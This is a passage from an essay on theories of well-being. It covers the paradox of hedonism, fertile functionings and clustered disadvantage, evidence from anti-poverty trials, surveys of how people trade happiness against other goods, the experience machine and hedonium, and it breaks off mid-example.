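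Whether someone is "too happy" depends on the theory of well-being. To a hedonist, a lower income matters only if it eventually makes the person less happy, and the happiest students may have lost nothing by spending more time with friends and getting slightly worse grades. An objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as a good would say they lost something. Oishi and colleagues found the level of happiness that is best for earning money or finishing school, which is different from the level that is best for a person's life.

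A more precise figure for the optimum proved to have no valid basis. Oishi and colleagues cite a 2005 paper in which Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed that people function best with at least about three positive emotions for each negative one, and that the benefits break down above a ratio of 11.6. Losada had calculated these limits from equations for fluid flow. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013) showed in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* that nothing justified applying the equations to emotions, and the journal withdrew the mathematical part of the 2005 paper.

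### When a good mood gets in the way

In *A Dark Side of Happiness?* (2011), Gruber, Mauss and Tamir argued that happiness can do harm when people have too much of it, feel it at the wrong time, pursue it in the wrong way, or feel the wrong kind. Mania, a state of intense elation in people with bipolar disorder, is the clearest case of too much happiness. People in a manic episode may feel wonderful while they spend their savings, sleep very little and take serious risks.

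Happiness can come at the wrong time. If a good mood signals that all is well, a person has less reason to check things carefully. In experiments that Oishi and colleagues describe, people in a good mood did worse on logic problems and moral reasoning and relied more on stereotypes when judging others. Lyubomirsky and colleagues add that a mildly unhappy person might be better at monitoring a nuclear power plant, a job that calls for constant suspicion.

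Happiness seems to make people careless mainly when nobody tells them that care is needed, and they can often correct for it. In one experiment, happy people stopped relying on stereotypes when they learned they would have to justify their judgments. In others, people in a good mood took more risks than usual when the stakes were low, but fewer when they could lose something that mattered.

Even the happiest people in these studies sometimes felt bad. Diener and Martin Seligman found that the happiest college students had ups and downs, and most people who rated their lives 10 out of 10 in the World Values Survey had felt some negative emotion in the past few weeks. Lyubomirsky and colleagues think this helps them, because they can still tell from worry or disappointment that something has gone wrong. A drug or device that removed such feelings altogether would take people outside the range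 anyone has studied, so the benefits of ordinary happiness would be a poor guide to its effects.

### Aiming at happiness

The remaining danger is the paradox of hedonism, the tendency of pleasure to shrink when people aim at it directly. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who described it in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought the desire for pleasure defeats itself only when it becomes too dominant. He was sympathetic to hedonism and did not think the paradox refuted it. He believed that people who understand the danger can, for example, put pleasure out of their minds while they play a game and care about winning.

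In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* (2011), Mauss, Tamir and colleagues had some women read a newspaper article on how important happiness is, while others read a version that praised accurate judgment instead. Each woman then watched either a happy or a sad film clip. Among those who saw the happy clip, the women who had read about happiness felt less happy than the others, apparently because they were disappointed in their own reaction. The two groups did not differ after the sad clip, which nobody expects to enjoy.

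Suppose, with invented numbers, that a film clip gives a viewer 6 units of pleasure, but she loses half a unit for each unit by which it falls short of what she expected. A woman who expected 5 still gets 6, while one who expected 8 gets 5. This mechanism differs from Sidgwick's because the high standard lowers her pleasure even if she is fully absorbed in the film. Lyubomirsky and colleagues mention a similar effect for goals in general: people who attach great importance to their goals are happier when they succeed and feel worse when they fail.

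The experiment was small, and it measured feelings over a few minutes. Later work suggests that wanting to be happy is mostly harmless in itself. *Unpacking the pursuit of happiness* (Zerwas, Ford and colleagues, 2024) separated people who aspire to happiness from people who worry about whether they are happy enough, and only the worriers had lower well-being. Culture may matter too. Ford and colleagues (2015) found that people more motivated to pursue happiness had lower well-being in the United States but higher well-being in Russia and East Asia, possibly because people in those places are more likely to pursue it by spending time with others.

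For someone who wants as much pleasure as possible, the paradox is a reason to care about friends, music and work for their own sake, since that is how they give the most pleasure. This protects these other goods from being cut back, but only to a limited extent. Sidgwick thought the paradox applied to active enjoyments, such as sport, study and conversation, and was scarcely visible in passive pleasures of the senses. Portenoy's patient aimed directly at the sensations from her electrode and got them without needing to care about anything else.

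## Goods that secure other goods, and disadvantages that spread

Philosophers who write about poverty have also studied how one good affects the others, but they start with people who have too little and ask which losses worsen the rest of a life and which gains improve it. If a good helps people get other goods, anyone who pursues the others has a reason to keep it. How well this protects that good depends on how heavily the others rely on it, and on whether they still do once a person has a fair amount of it.

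### Functionings

The terms *functioning* and *capability* come from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being healthy, being well fed or having friends. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) repeats Sen's example of two people who are not eating, one starving and the other fasting. Their functioning is the same, but only the person fasting could eat if she chose. Nussbaum thinks governments should aim at capabilities and leave people free not to use them, so she opposes policies that make adults live healthily.

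Sen's account of how people achieve functionings fits into one formula, which Binder and Coad, in *Disentangling the Circularity in Sen's Capability Approach*, set out as

$$b = f(c(x) \mid z).$$

Here $x$ is what a person owns or can use, $c(x)$ is the set of their useful properties, and $z$ covers personal, social and environmental circumstances, such as a disability, the law or the climate. The function $f$ is the person's way of turning all this into $b$, a list of functionings. A loaf of bread contains the same calories whoever owns it, but it gives less nourishment to someone with a parasitic disease.

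Health is on the left of this formula, as a result, but it also belongs on the right, as a cause, because sick people may lose their jobs and get less out of their food. Binder and Coad call this the "circularity problem". Economists find it a nuisance because they have to decide which variable explains which, but it is also the part of the theory most relevant to what happens to the other goods when one of them rises.

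### Fertile functionings and corrosive disadvantages

Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit introduced the terms *fertile functioning* and *corrosive disadvantage* in their book *Disadvantage* (2007). A fertile functioning is an achievement in one area of life that is likely to bring benefits in others, and a corrosive disadvantage is one that is likely to spread to other areas. Their paper *On Fertile Functionings* (2013) lists drug addiction, homelessness and possibly uncontrollable debt as corrosive, and mentions growing support for the idea that self-control is fertile. They had also guessed that a supportive network of friends would be fertile.

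For the book they interviewed people in Britain and Israel, including recent immigrants. According to Nussbaum, they found that security about the future was overwhelmingly important to people's ability to use and enjoy everything else. In Berges's *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (2006), Wolff explains that someone on a temporary contract may earn as much as a permanent colleague and never spend a day out of work, yet still be worse off. A man who has to borrow for an expensive wedding, for example, would be unwise to marry until he has a steady job. Wolff calls this damage that insecurity does to other parts of a person's life "planning blight".

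Nussbaum's own example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who left a violent husband. The violence had harmed her health, her emotional life, her friendships and her ability to plan. Her brothers lent her money, but they could have demanded it back or turned her out of the house at any time. A loan from SEWA, an association of self-employed women, was secure as long as she worked and kept up the payments. It let her stay away from her husband, earn a living, take part in politics and make friends. Her case shows how one good can support others, but we can't tell how often loans have these effects from a single life chosen to illustrate the idea.

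### Finding and breaking up clusters

Wolff and de-Shalit wanted to tell governments whom to help first. If well-being consists of several goods, it seems that nobody can say who is worst off without deciding how much each good counts. They call this the "indexing problem". Their answer is that disadvantages *cluster*, meaning that people who do badly in one respect usually do badly in several, so the same people are worst off under different weights.

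| Person | Clustered society | Declustered society |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2, 3, 2 | 2, 7, 6 |
| Ben | 6, 5, 7 | 6, 2, 7 |
| Cy | 7, 7, 6 | 7, 6, 2 |

In the first society, Ann is worst off however the goods are weighted, because she comes last on all of them. In the second, each person is worst off if the good they lack counts double. Wolff thinks the second kind of society is much closer to equality, and he wants governments to "decluster" disadvantage until it is debatable who is worst off. It is best to start with the disadvantages that cause other disadvantages and the functionings that secure other functionings.

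The method would miss someone with one terrible problem and no others, such as a prosperous, popular person in constant pain. Declustering also affects how we should read surveys, because a weaker correlation between health and income could mean that a government had protected people's health from the effects of poverty.

### Having friends or being able to make them

Nussbaum adopted these ideas but objected to the terms. She thinks Wolff and de-Shalit blur functionings and capabilities, and suspects that "alliteration has superseded theoretical clarity". When they say that affiliation is fertile, for example, they leave it unclear whether having friends helps or being able to make them does. She prefers to speak of fertile capabilities as well, and adds that a capability may be fertile in one place and not in another. Credit was fertile for Vasanti, but elsewhere education or owning land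 might be.

In their 2013 reply, Wolff and de-Shalit still describe a fertile functioning as an achievement. I suspect that only some goods have to be achieved to secure others. The alto drove the biology teacher to the hospital only because the two had become friends. But land can protect a wife who never leaves her husband, because he knows that she could. A person who lets friendships lapse while pursuing some other good therefore loses the benefits of friendship quickly, but may keep the benefits of an unused option for years.

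Nussbaum also gives affiliation and practical reason (the ability to plan one's own life) a special place among the capabilities, but her argument is about how people should have the other goods, not about what causes them. She thinks feeding people without giving them any say in what they eat treats them like infants, and this objection would hold even if having a say made nobody healthier.

### Help that costs something else

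Goods can conflict sharply for people who have very little of any of them. Nussbaum describes poor parents in Gujarat who may feel they have to keep a child out of school because the family needs the child's wages to survive. Sen writes about honey gatherers in Bengal who earn their living in forests where tigers may kill them. Will Snell, who heads the Fairness Foundation, quotes a passage in *Disadvantage* that treats having to make some functionings insecure to secure others as a disadvantage in itself, when luckier people don't face that choice.

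Nussbaum thinks that whether the parents choose schooling or food, the child is denied something that a just society would guarantee. Economists would ask how the parents should trade one against the other, but she would rather ask how to remove the conflict. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more to the family than the child's lost wages, and she reports that this almost wiped out illiteracy there. The conflict came from the family's budget, and the state removed it by enlarging that budget with money it could have spent on something else.

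Governments can also create conflicts between goods. In the 1960s and 1970s, Britain moved people from slums into tower blocks with better heating, plumbing and kitchens. Wolff says this improved their lives on the whole, but also broke up communities and led to loneliness, addiction and ill health. He blames "tunnel vision", in which officials pursue one objective as cheaply as possible and don't notice its other effects. Better housing doesn't have to separate people from their neighbors, and a slightly more expensive way of providing it might have been better all things considered.

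Wolff also concludes that well-being must be plural, since one policy can leave people better off in one respect and worse off in another. But a hedonist can reply that warm rooms and lonely evenings both affect how much pleasure a tenant has, so the move had good and bad effects on a single quantity.

### Fifteen waves of a British survey

Binder and Coad used 15 annual waves of the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same people every year, to test how functionings affect one another between 1991 and 2006. They measured happiness with a 12-question test of mental well-being, scored from 1 to 37. They measured health by combining people's ratings of their own health with their doctor visits, hospital days and accidents. They used weekly grocery spending as a proxy for being well nourished, and the number of cars in the household as a proxy for being able to move around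 freely.

Comparing happy people with unhappy people would mix up the effects of happiness with those of personality, so Binder and Coad looked only at changes. They used a *vector autoregression*, a set of equations in which the change in each variable depends on earlier changes in all of them:

$$\Delta b_t = \alpha + \beta_1 \Delta b_{t-1} + \beta_2 \Delta b_{t-2} + \gamma X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

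Here $\Delta b_t$ is the list of changes in year $t$, and $X$ holds age, sex, region and similar facts. The tables of numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ show which changes tend to come before others. The next table gives the statistically significant links over one or two years. The links for social life and housing come from a shorter run of the survey.

| After a rise in | These tended to rise | These tended to fall |
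|---|---|---|
| Happiness | health, grocery spending, cars, income, social life | none |
| Income | grocery spending, cars | happiness, health |
| Health | happiness, cars | grocery spending |
| Cars | grocery spending, income | health |
| Social life | happiness | housing |

By this measure happiness is the most fertile functioning, which fits the argument of Lyubomirsky and colleagues. A better social life, which Wolff and de-Shalit had guessed would be fertile, was followed by gains in happiness but not in health or income. Two years may be too short to see the benefits of a friendship, and most people in the survey probably had some friends already.

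The links are also so weak that hardly anyone would notice the changes in their own life. When happiness rose by 5.2 points, a typical year's fluctuation, health later rose by about 0.05 standard deviations and income by about 0.7%. When someone's income doubled, their happiness fell by about 0.1 points out of 37 the following year.

Binder and Coad don't claim to have shown causes. Someone who meets a new partner may be happier one year and have a higher household income the next, even though the happiness didn't raise the income. Their happiness measure also overlaps with mental health, which could explain part of its link with health. With so many links tested, a few will be significant by chance. The finding that better health leads women to spend less on food may be one of these, since it is hard to think of another explanation.

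They also found that a rise in happiness was usually followed by a fall, and they suggest that people adapt to whatever made them happier. The pattern is weak evidence for that. If happiness varied at random around a stable level, the two coefficients linking changes in happiness to earlier changes would be about −0.67 and −0.33. The actual coefficients were −0.56 and −0.28, so most of the effect could come from people being interviewed in an unusually good or bad week.

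### Livestock and coaching in six countries

Experiments give better evidence about causes. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015), in *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor*, ran six randomized trials with 10,495 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. The program, which the Bangladeshi organization BRAC designed, offered the poorest families in a village a "big push" out of poverty. Each family chose an asset, usually animals such as goats, chickens or guinea pigs. For about two years it also received training, regular home visits, some food or cash, a way to save and, everywhere except Ethiopia, some help with health. On average, the program cost as much per household as the household consumed in a year.

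The researchers compared families who got the program with similar families who didn't, when it ended and again about a year later.

| Outcome | Gain when the program ended (standard deviations) | About a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Income and revenue | 0.38 | smaller, still significant |
| Assets | 0.26 | no sign of fading |
| Consumption per person | 0.12 | no sign of fading |
| Food security | 0.11 | no sign of fading |
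| Mental health | 0.10 | smaller, still significant |
| Political involvement | 0.064 | still significant |
| Women's empowerment | 0.046 | no longer significant |
| Physical health | 0.034 | no longer significant |

Everything improved, and some of the gains lasted after the visits and payments stopped, as one would expect if the assets were fertile. But the effect on income was about eleven times the effect on physical health, although most of the families also got health education or basic care. Consumption was about $4.55 per person a month higher than the comparison group's $78.80. A family that is still very poor after such a gain might not become much healthier in three years.

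The trials don't show which part of the program caused the gains. Mental health may have improved because families had more money, or because somebody visited every week and encouraged them. Banerjee and colleagues claimed only that the whole package was enough to produce lasting gains, not that every part was necessary.

The families also spent more time working. The researchers counted this as an improvement, which is reasonable when people are short of work, but the ten outcomes did not include leisure, and Nussbaum lists play as a central capability. In India, about a third of the families who won a place turned it down. Some women gave up the chance of a higher income because they feared that their husbands would mismanage the animals and that they would lose face in the village.

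Later results differ between countries. Banerjee, Duflo and Garima Sharma followed the Indian families for ten years and found that their consumption was 0.6 standard deviations above the comparison group's and their health 0.2 above. The gains grew for seven years and then held steady. In Ethiopia, Nathan Barker and colleagues found that the gains had shrunk after seven years. The Indian result suggests that a three-year study can miss health benefits that take longer to appear.

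### Whether the support fades

Cash has done less for other goods in the United States. In one trial, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Sarah Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments reduced stress and made food easier to afford in the first year, but that these gains then faded and physical health didn't improve. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that the recipients worked a little over an hour less a week and had more leisure. In another trial, Baby's First Years, mothers on low incomes received either $333 or $20 a month after a child was born. Four years later, the researchers found no clear difference in the children's development between the two groups.

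An obvious explanation is that above some threshold, gains in one good gradually stop producing gains in others. More money helps a hungry person become healthier, but does little for the health of someone who already has enough to eat. The comparison between poor and rich countries fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the programs differed in many other ways. The Indian families received animals, training and weekly visits, while the Americans received only money. The Americans also seem to have spent part of their money on leisure, a gain in another good that a trial focused on health could easily overlook.

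Binder and Coad suggest thresholds of their own for cars and housing. An increase in cars was followed by higher incomes for women, but the link was not statistically significant for men. They propose that men already had enough cars, with an average of 1.32 per household against 1.15 for women. But the two estimates are almost the same, 0.0122 for women and 0.0095 for men, and each has a margin of error several times the difference, so the data give no good reason to think that the effect differs. They also found that changes in housing had few links with other goods, and suggest this is probably because British housing was already good. That is plausible, though their housing data cover fewer years, and better housing did come before a better social life.

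The best test would give the same help to people in the same place who start at very different levels. Until somebody does that for several goods, a threshold is a reasonable guess. It would differ in kind from Nussbaum's threshold, which is the minimum a just society owes its citizens. People could reach her minimum and still gain a great deal in other areas from more education or security.

### A good kept only for its usefulness

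Suppose that someone cares only about pleasure, but needs health to enjoy anything. The following model is an illustration, and its numbers come from no study. The person divides one unit of time between health effort $H$, such as exercise and cooking properly, and leisure $T$, so that $H + T = 1$. Pleasure is

$$P = H^{0.3} \times T^{0.7}.$$

More health effort adds pleasure at the rate $0.3P/H$ but uses up leisure, which adds pleasure at the rate $0.7P/T$. Pleasure is highest where the two rates are equal, at $H = 0.3$.

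| Health effort | Pleasure | Gain rate from more health effort | Loss rate from less leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.79 |

Someone who starts with a health effort of 0.1 neglects their health so badly that they can't enjoy their free time. Pursuing pleasure leads them to triple that effort to 0.3, and their pleasure rises from 0.47 to 0.54. Someone who starts at 0.6 and pursues pleasure also ends at 0.3. Their pleasure rises more, from 0.45 to 0.54, but they lose some of their health because they halve their effort.

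Unlike the uncounted goods in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, health effort never reaches its floor in this model, because cutting it below 0.3 loses more pleasure than the extra leisure adds. There is still a trade-off above 0.3, where pleasure can rise only if health effort falls.

This protection depends on the form of the equation, in which someone with no health effort gets no pleasure. Suppose instead that $P = 0.3H + 0.7T$. Health effort still adds to pleasure, but an hour of leisure always adds more, so the maximizer gives up health effort completely. A good is safe only if each further loss of it does more damage to the others. This is true of food but probably not of knowledge of history. It may be true of friendship, if losing one's last friend hurts much more than losing one of ten.

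The protection also weakens if people find another way to get the same benefit. If medicine improved so much that, in the formula for pleasure, the exponent on health effort fell from 0.3 to 0.01 and the exponent on leisure rose to 0.99, the maximizer would cut health effort to 0.01. Pleasure would be much higher, at 0.95. A hedonist would not object, but someone who also valued fitness for its own sake would.

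Near the point of maximum pleasure, keeping more of the useful good lowers pleasure very little. In the original model, raising health effort by a third, from 0.3 to 0.4, lowers pleasure by only about 2%. Someone who valued each unit of health effort for itself as much as 0.4 units of pleasure would choose 0.5 and give up about 8% of the greatest possible pleasure.

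## How people choose when happiness and other goods conflict

The person in the last model gave up 8% of the greatest possible pleasure to stay healthier, but only because the model used an invented number for how much they valued health. Researchers have tried to measure such numbers in real people by making them choose between happiness and other goods. A *rate of exchange* here is the amount of one good that somebody would accept losing for a unit of another. It differs from the slope of the Pareto frontier, which is the amount they would have to lose. A lawyer might accept losing two evenings a week with friends for a promotion that requires her to give up only one, or none.

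### Choosing between two lives

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, gave 6,437 people in Britain and 6,555 in the United States pairs of imaginary lives. In each pair, one life felt better to the person living it, and the other had more income, better health, a family, a more successful career or more education. For example, in one life a person felt satisfied but didn't have enough money to get by, and in the other they had enough money but didn't feel satisfied. "Feeling better" meant satisfaction with life in some pairs, day-to-day happiness in others, and a sense of doing worthwhile things in the rest.

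People chose the life that felt better about 60% of the time, but the share depended heavily on the rival good. Among British respondents, 77% chose satisfaction over a successful career, between 61% and 66% chose it over income, family or education, and only 31% chose it over health.

Some pairs of lives were described more fully. Michael is healthy but grumpy and anxious, and rates his happiness at 4 out of 10. Justin has a chronic disease that makes long walks difficult and causes moderate pain several times a day, but he is cheerful and rates his happiness at 8. If a group splits evenly between two such lives, its typical member must be close to indifferent, which lets us estimate roughly how much happiness makes up for a given loss of health. Americans split nearly evenly when health was the competing good, with 46% to 56% preferring the happier life. Four points of happiness were therefore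 worth about as much to the typical American as the difference between Michael's health and Justin's. British respondents valued health somewhat more.

Someone who cared only about happiness would choose the happier life over all five alternatives. With the short descriptions, well under 20% of people did this, except when the choice concerned day-to-day happiness. The highest share was about 30%, with the fuller descriptions.

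People might choose a life that they don't think is best for them, perhaps for their family's sake. Adler and colleagues therefore also asked which life was better, and the answers hardly changed. In Britain, when the lives were described briefly, 60% of choices and 61% of judgments favored the happier one. This similarity is a problem for hedonists who hope that people choose other goods only out of duty or habit.

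A hedonist can still reply that people didn't fully accept the descriptions. Anyone who suspects that Justin's cheerfulness won't last has a reason to choose Michael's life, even if they care only about happiness. The researchers asked a separate group how likely such lives were, and in nearly every case fewer than 20% called them unlikely. Outright disbelief therefore probably doesn't explain the choices, but people who believe that someone in poor health could be cheerful may still imagine that they would be miserable in that position.

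The answers also depended on what people already had. In the short descriptions, British parents of three or more children were 10 percentage points less likely than childless people to choose the happier life, and the richest group was 10 points less likely than the poorest. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of 4,000 people, found that happier people were more likely to choose happy lives and healthier people to choose healthy ones. If each further unit of a good were worth less than the one before, healthy people should have been more willing to give up some health. Perhaps people prefer what they know, or perhaps those who value health most have looked after it. In either case, the rate at which people would trade one good for the other varies from person to person.

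### What people choose and what they expect to make them happy

A description that states how happy someone is may seem artificial. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) left happiness out of the options and asked people to predict it. One question described a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and about 6 hours of sleep. People reported which job they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The 2,699 participants were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University.

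The two answers matched 83% of the time, and most of the mismatches went in the same direction. The table gives results for the Cornell students, excluding those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Options | Expected the first to make them happier but chose the second | Expected the second to make them happier but chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep, or a higher income | 23% | 1% |
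| A more sociable college, or a highly selective one | 22% | 3% |
| Work they were interested in, or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
| An apple, or an orange | 3% | 2% |

The fruit question was a check on the method, since only enjoyment should matter in that choice. If careless answers explained the disagreements, the figures in the first three rows would be about equal in both directions, as they are for the fruit.

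The researchers also asked the students to compare each pair of options on eleven other aspects of life, then fitted an equation that predicts choice from happiness and these eleven aspects. A one-point advantage in the student's own happiness moved the choice by 0.46 points on a six-point scale. The same advantage moved it by 0.12 for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

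The rate of exchange between another good and happiness is the ratio of their figures. In the average question, a student who loses one point of purpose needs $0.12/0.46 = 0.26$ points of happiness for the choice to stay the same. In the choice between interesting work and a practical career, the figures were 0.17 for purpose and 0.27 for happiness, a rate of 0.63, and the rate for the family's happiness was 0.78. Happiness seems to count for less, relative to other goods, in decisions that shape a life than in the average question.

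These rates are less precise than they look. The scale ran from one option being "definitely better" to the other being "definitely better", so answers reflected both how sure people were and how large a difference they expected. A student who is certain that a practical career would please her parents a little gives the same answer as one who is certain it would delight them.

Some people may have chosen badly by their own standards. When people were asked both what they would choose and what they would want themselves to choose, their answers differed in 28% of cases. Goods other than happiness still mattered when the researchers left those cases out, or used the choice people wanted to make. Only 7% of the students thought that any mismatch between their choices and their predictions was a mistake.

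Agreement between choice and expected happiness doesn't prove that a person would never give up happiness, because that question may have required giving up too much of it. Some Denver patients chose between an easier life with more money and a career that would bring fame after death, at three different incomes. On average, 12% made a choice that conflicted with their expected happiness at any one income, but 22% did so at one or more of the three. The 83% agreement therefore overstates how many people always put happiness first.

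Adler and colleagues describe a study with a contrary result. In 2015 Fleurbaey and Schwandt asked Americans to think of feasible changes that would raise their well-being scores, and concluded that about 90% of them try to maximize their well-being. Both findings could be right. If people can rarely raise their happiness much by giving up something else they value, they will seem to maximize it in daily life and still refuse when a researcher asks them to give up a lot for more happiness.

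### Medical students ranking their first jobs

In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin and the same co-authors studied a choice with real consequences rather than a hypothetical one. Graduating American medical students rank the hospital training programs, or residencies, where they would like to spend the next three to seven years, and a central system matches students with programs. The system is designed so that honest ranking is the best strategy for nearly every student.

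The researchers surveyed 561 students from 23 schools shortly after the students submitted their program rankings. The students rated their top four programs from 1 to 100 on features such as prestige, social life and career prospects, and on how happy and how satisfied with life they expected to be there. The researchers then estimated how much each feature counted towards the rankings and towards expected happiness and satisfaction.

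| Feature | Weight in choice | Weight in expected happiness | Weight in expected life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Future career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Appeal to the student's partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A weight $\beta$ gives the probability of preferring one of two programs that differ only on that feature. If the gap in ratings is $d$ points, the probability of preferring the higher-rated program is

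$$P = \frac{e^{\beta d/100}}{1 + e^{\beta d/100}}.$$

If one program had a 20-point advantage in prestige over another, a student would choose it 62% of the time but would expect to be happier there only 50% of the time.

Economists call the ratio of two weights the *marginal rate of substitution*. In students' choices, prestige has $2.5/1.6$, or about 1.6, times the weight of social life, so ten points of prestige make up for about 16 points of social life. In expected life satisfaction, they make up for fewer than three points of social life, and in expected happiness for none. If one program had ten more points of prestige and 16 fewer points of social life than another, students would be about equally likely to choose either, but by these estimates only 37% would expect to be happier at the more prestigious one.

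Hedonists can explain these choices by saying that students accept a few unhappy years for a happier career. Benjamin and his co-authors tested this by also asking how happy students expected to be in their first ten years of practice, in the rest of their careers and in retirement. They combined the four periods using the weights that best predicted the students' choices. Prestige and the program's appeal to a partner still each had a weight of only 0.3 in this combined measure. The students did not expect later happiness to make up the difference, but happiness in the distant future is hard to predict, so the test can't exclude the hedonist's explanation.

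Some of the gap reflects concern for other people. For example, a student who moves to a city that suits her husband may be giving up happiness for his sake. A hedonist would count that as a loss to her, but a desire theorist could count it as a gain if she wanted their life together to go well.

The gap could well be larger than these figures suggest. Students who had just ranked a program first might have convinced themselves they would be happy there, which would bring the two sets of weights closer together. But only about 18% of the students who received the survey completed it, and prestige may matter more to medical students than to most people.

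### Accepting a loss and having to make one

Students' choices and expectations usually agreed. When a student placed one program above another on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, they had also ranked it higher 80% of the time. The two can agree this often despite their very different weights because a program that is better on nearly everything comes out ahead with either set. The difference in weights matters only when a student has to give up one feature to get another.

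Even among the students' favorite programs, ratings of most features tended to rise together. This is a little surprising, because choosing programs for their overall appeal should make the features look more opposed, as selecting people by their total did in the example of pleasure and friendship. The ratings may have risen together partly because students who liked a program overrated everything about it. Still, the ratings don't suggest that prestigious hospitals generally have worse social lives.

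Adler and colleagues built the conflict into their pairs, and the scenarios about jobs and colleges did much the same, so none of these studies can show that happiness actually competes with the other goods. They do show that most people would give up some happiness if the goods competed, and that many expect to face such choices over work and money. Whether earning more really requires sleeping less depends on the job.

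The rates are also a poor guide to extremes. The residency estimates treat every point of social life as worth the same, for simplicity, but a student who would give up 16 points for some prestige might refuse any amount of prestige if it meant having no friends. Adler and colleagues' fuller descriptions compare a happiness of 4 with one of 8, roughly the 10th and 75th percentiles in Britain, so they don't show what people would give up to go from 8 to 10. For the person with ten free hours, each gain in pleasure required giving up more friendship than the one before, and the loss that people would accept can change just as much.

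### Happy lives and meaningful lives

For *Some Key Differences Between a Happy Life and a Meaningful Life* (2013), Roy Baumeister and colleagues asked 397 American adults how happy and how meaningful their lives were, along with many questions about health, money, relationships and worries. The two ratings had a strong positive correlation, which contradicts Guzey's claim that happiness and meaning are perfectly opposed. But people whose needs were met and who lived in the present tended to be happier, while those who thought more about the past and future, gave more to others, and had more stress and worry tended to find their lives more meaningful.

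The survey can't show that a person must accept stress to have a meaningful life, partly because of how the researchers separated the ratings of happiness and meaning. They looked at which factors were associated with meaning among equally happy people, and with happiness among people whose lives were equally meaningful. Suppose that happiness and meaning have a correlation of 0.65, and that stress has a correlation of −0.20 with happiness and −0.05 with meaning. People under more stress then have slightly less meaning on average, but once happiness is held constant, the link between stress and meaning becomes positive, with a coefficient of about 0.14. Among equally happy people, those under more stress must have something else keeping them happy, and meaning is a likely candidate.

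The measures are also limited. People rated their lives on a few nearly identical statements, some with the word "happy" and some with "meaningful", without being told what a meaningful life was. If they consider struggle part of a meaningful life, stress will go with meaning by definition. A survey of a single group over a few weeks also can't show whether worry brings meaning or whether people worry about what is already meaningful to them, such as their children.

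Adler and colleagues provide a little evidence that people would rather have day-to-day happiness than a sense of worthwhile activity. When the descriptions were short, British respondents were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose a life with more day-to-day happiness over one with more of a rival good than to choose a life with a greater sense of worthwhile activity over one with more of that same good. With fuller descriptions, the gap was about 5 points.

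### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine is the extreme case, in which a person gives up every good except experience and gets the best experiences possible. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers reported that 84% of the students he asked about a version close to Nozick's declined to connect.

People might refuse to enter an experience machine because they value real friendships and achievements, or because they dislike leaving the life they have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard separated these motives by telling students that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. When he added nothing about their real lives, 46% wanted to stay. When their real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, 87% wanted to stay. When it was that of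 a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, they split evenly.

People's answers about Nozick's experience machine don't fit the view that contact with reality is worth more to them than any amount of pleasant experience, since they would then leave the machine whatever was waiting outside. Nor do the answers fit the view that it is worth nothing to them, since they would then have no reason to refuse a life in the machine that was better than their own. While 84% refused to enter, about half wanted to stay when they imagined already being inside, which suggests that much of the refusal is attachment to a familiar life. These were small groups of students imagining something that nobody can experience, so the exact percentages matter little.

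Weijers tried to remove that attachment by asking students about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who now had to live in one of them permanently. The students split almost evenly on which would be better for him.

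## Dividing the resources of a very large future

Nozick's experience machine would take up the rest of one person's life. A civilization with far better technology could devote everything it could reach, including other stars and galaxies, to a single welfare good. The other goods might then almost disappear, but the future would be so large that a tiny share of it might be enough for them.

### Hedonium

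*Hedonium* is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. MacAskill (2025), in the essay series *Better Futures*, traces the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. Nobody knows what hedonium would look like. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the same series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the most valuable arrangement of matter might be as big as a planet, or might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. It probably wouldn't be a group of friends, because friendship needs memories, conversation and other people. Someone who wanted only pleasure would use matter for these only if nothing that took less of it felt as good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that utilitarianism neither loves nor hates you, but "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else".

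Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the theories of well-being, which agree in everyday cases, to disagree once a civilization can design new kinds of beings. If it filled the universe with blissful "happiness machines" that had no autonomy or growth, an objective-list theorist might think it had lost almost everything of value. A hedonist might see a universe full of people who loved, strived and understood things as a tremendous waste of resources. Beings could also have all their preferences satisfied but feel very little, which would suit a desire theorist but neither of the others.

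Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilization has 1,000 units of matter. Each unit can support ordinary lives that contain 1 unit of pleasure and 1 of friendship, or it can become hedonium and produce 100 units of pleasure. Using all the matter for ordinary lives produces 1,000 units of each good. Turning it all into hedonium produces 100,000 units of pleasure and no friendship.

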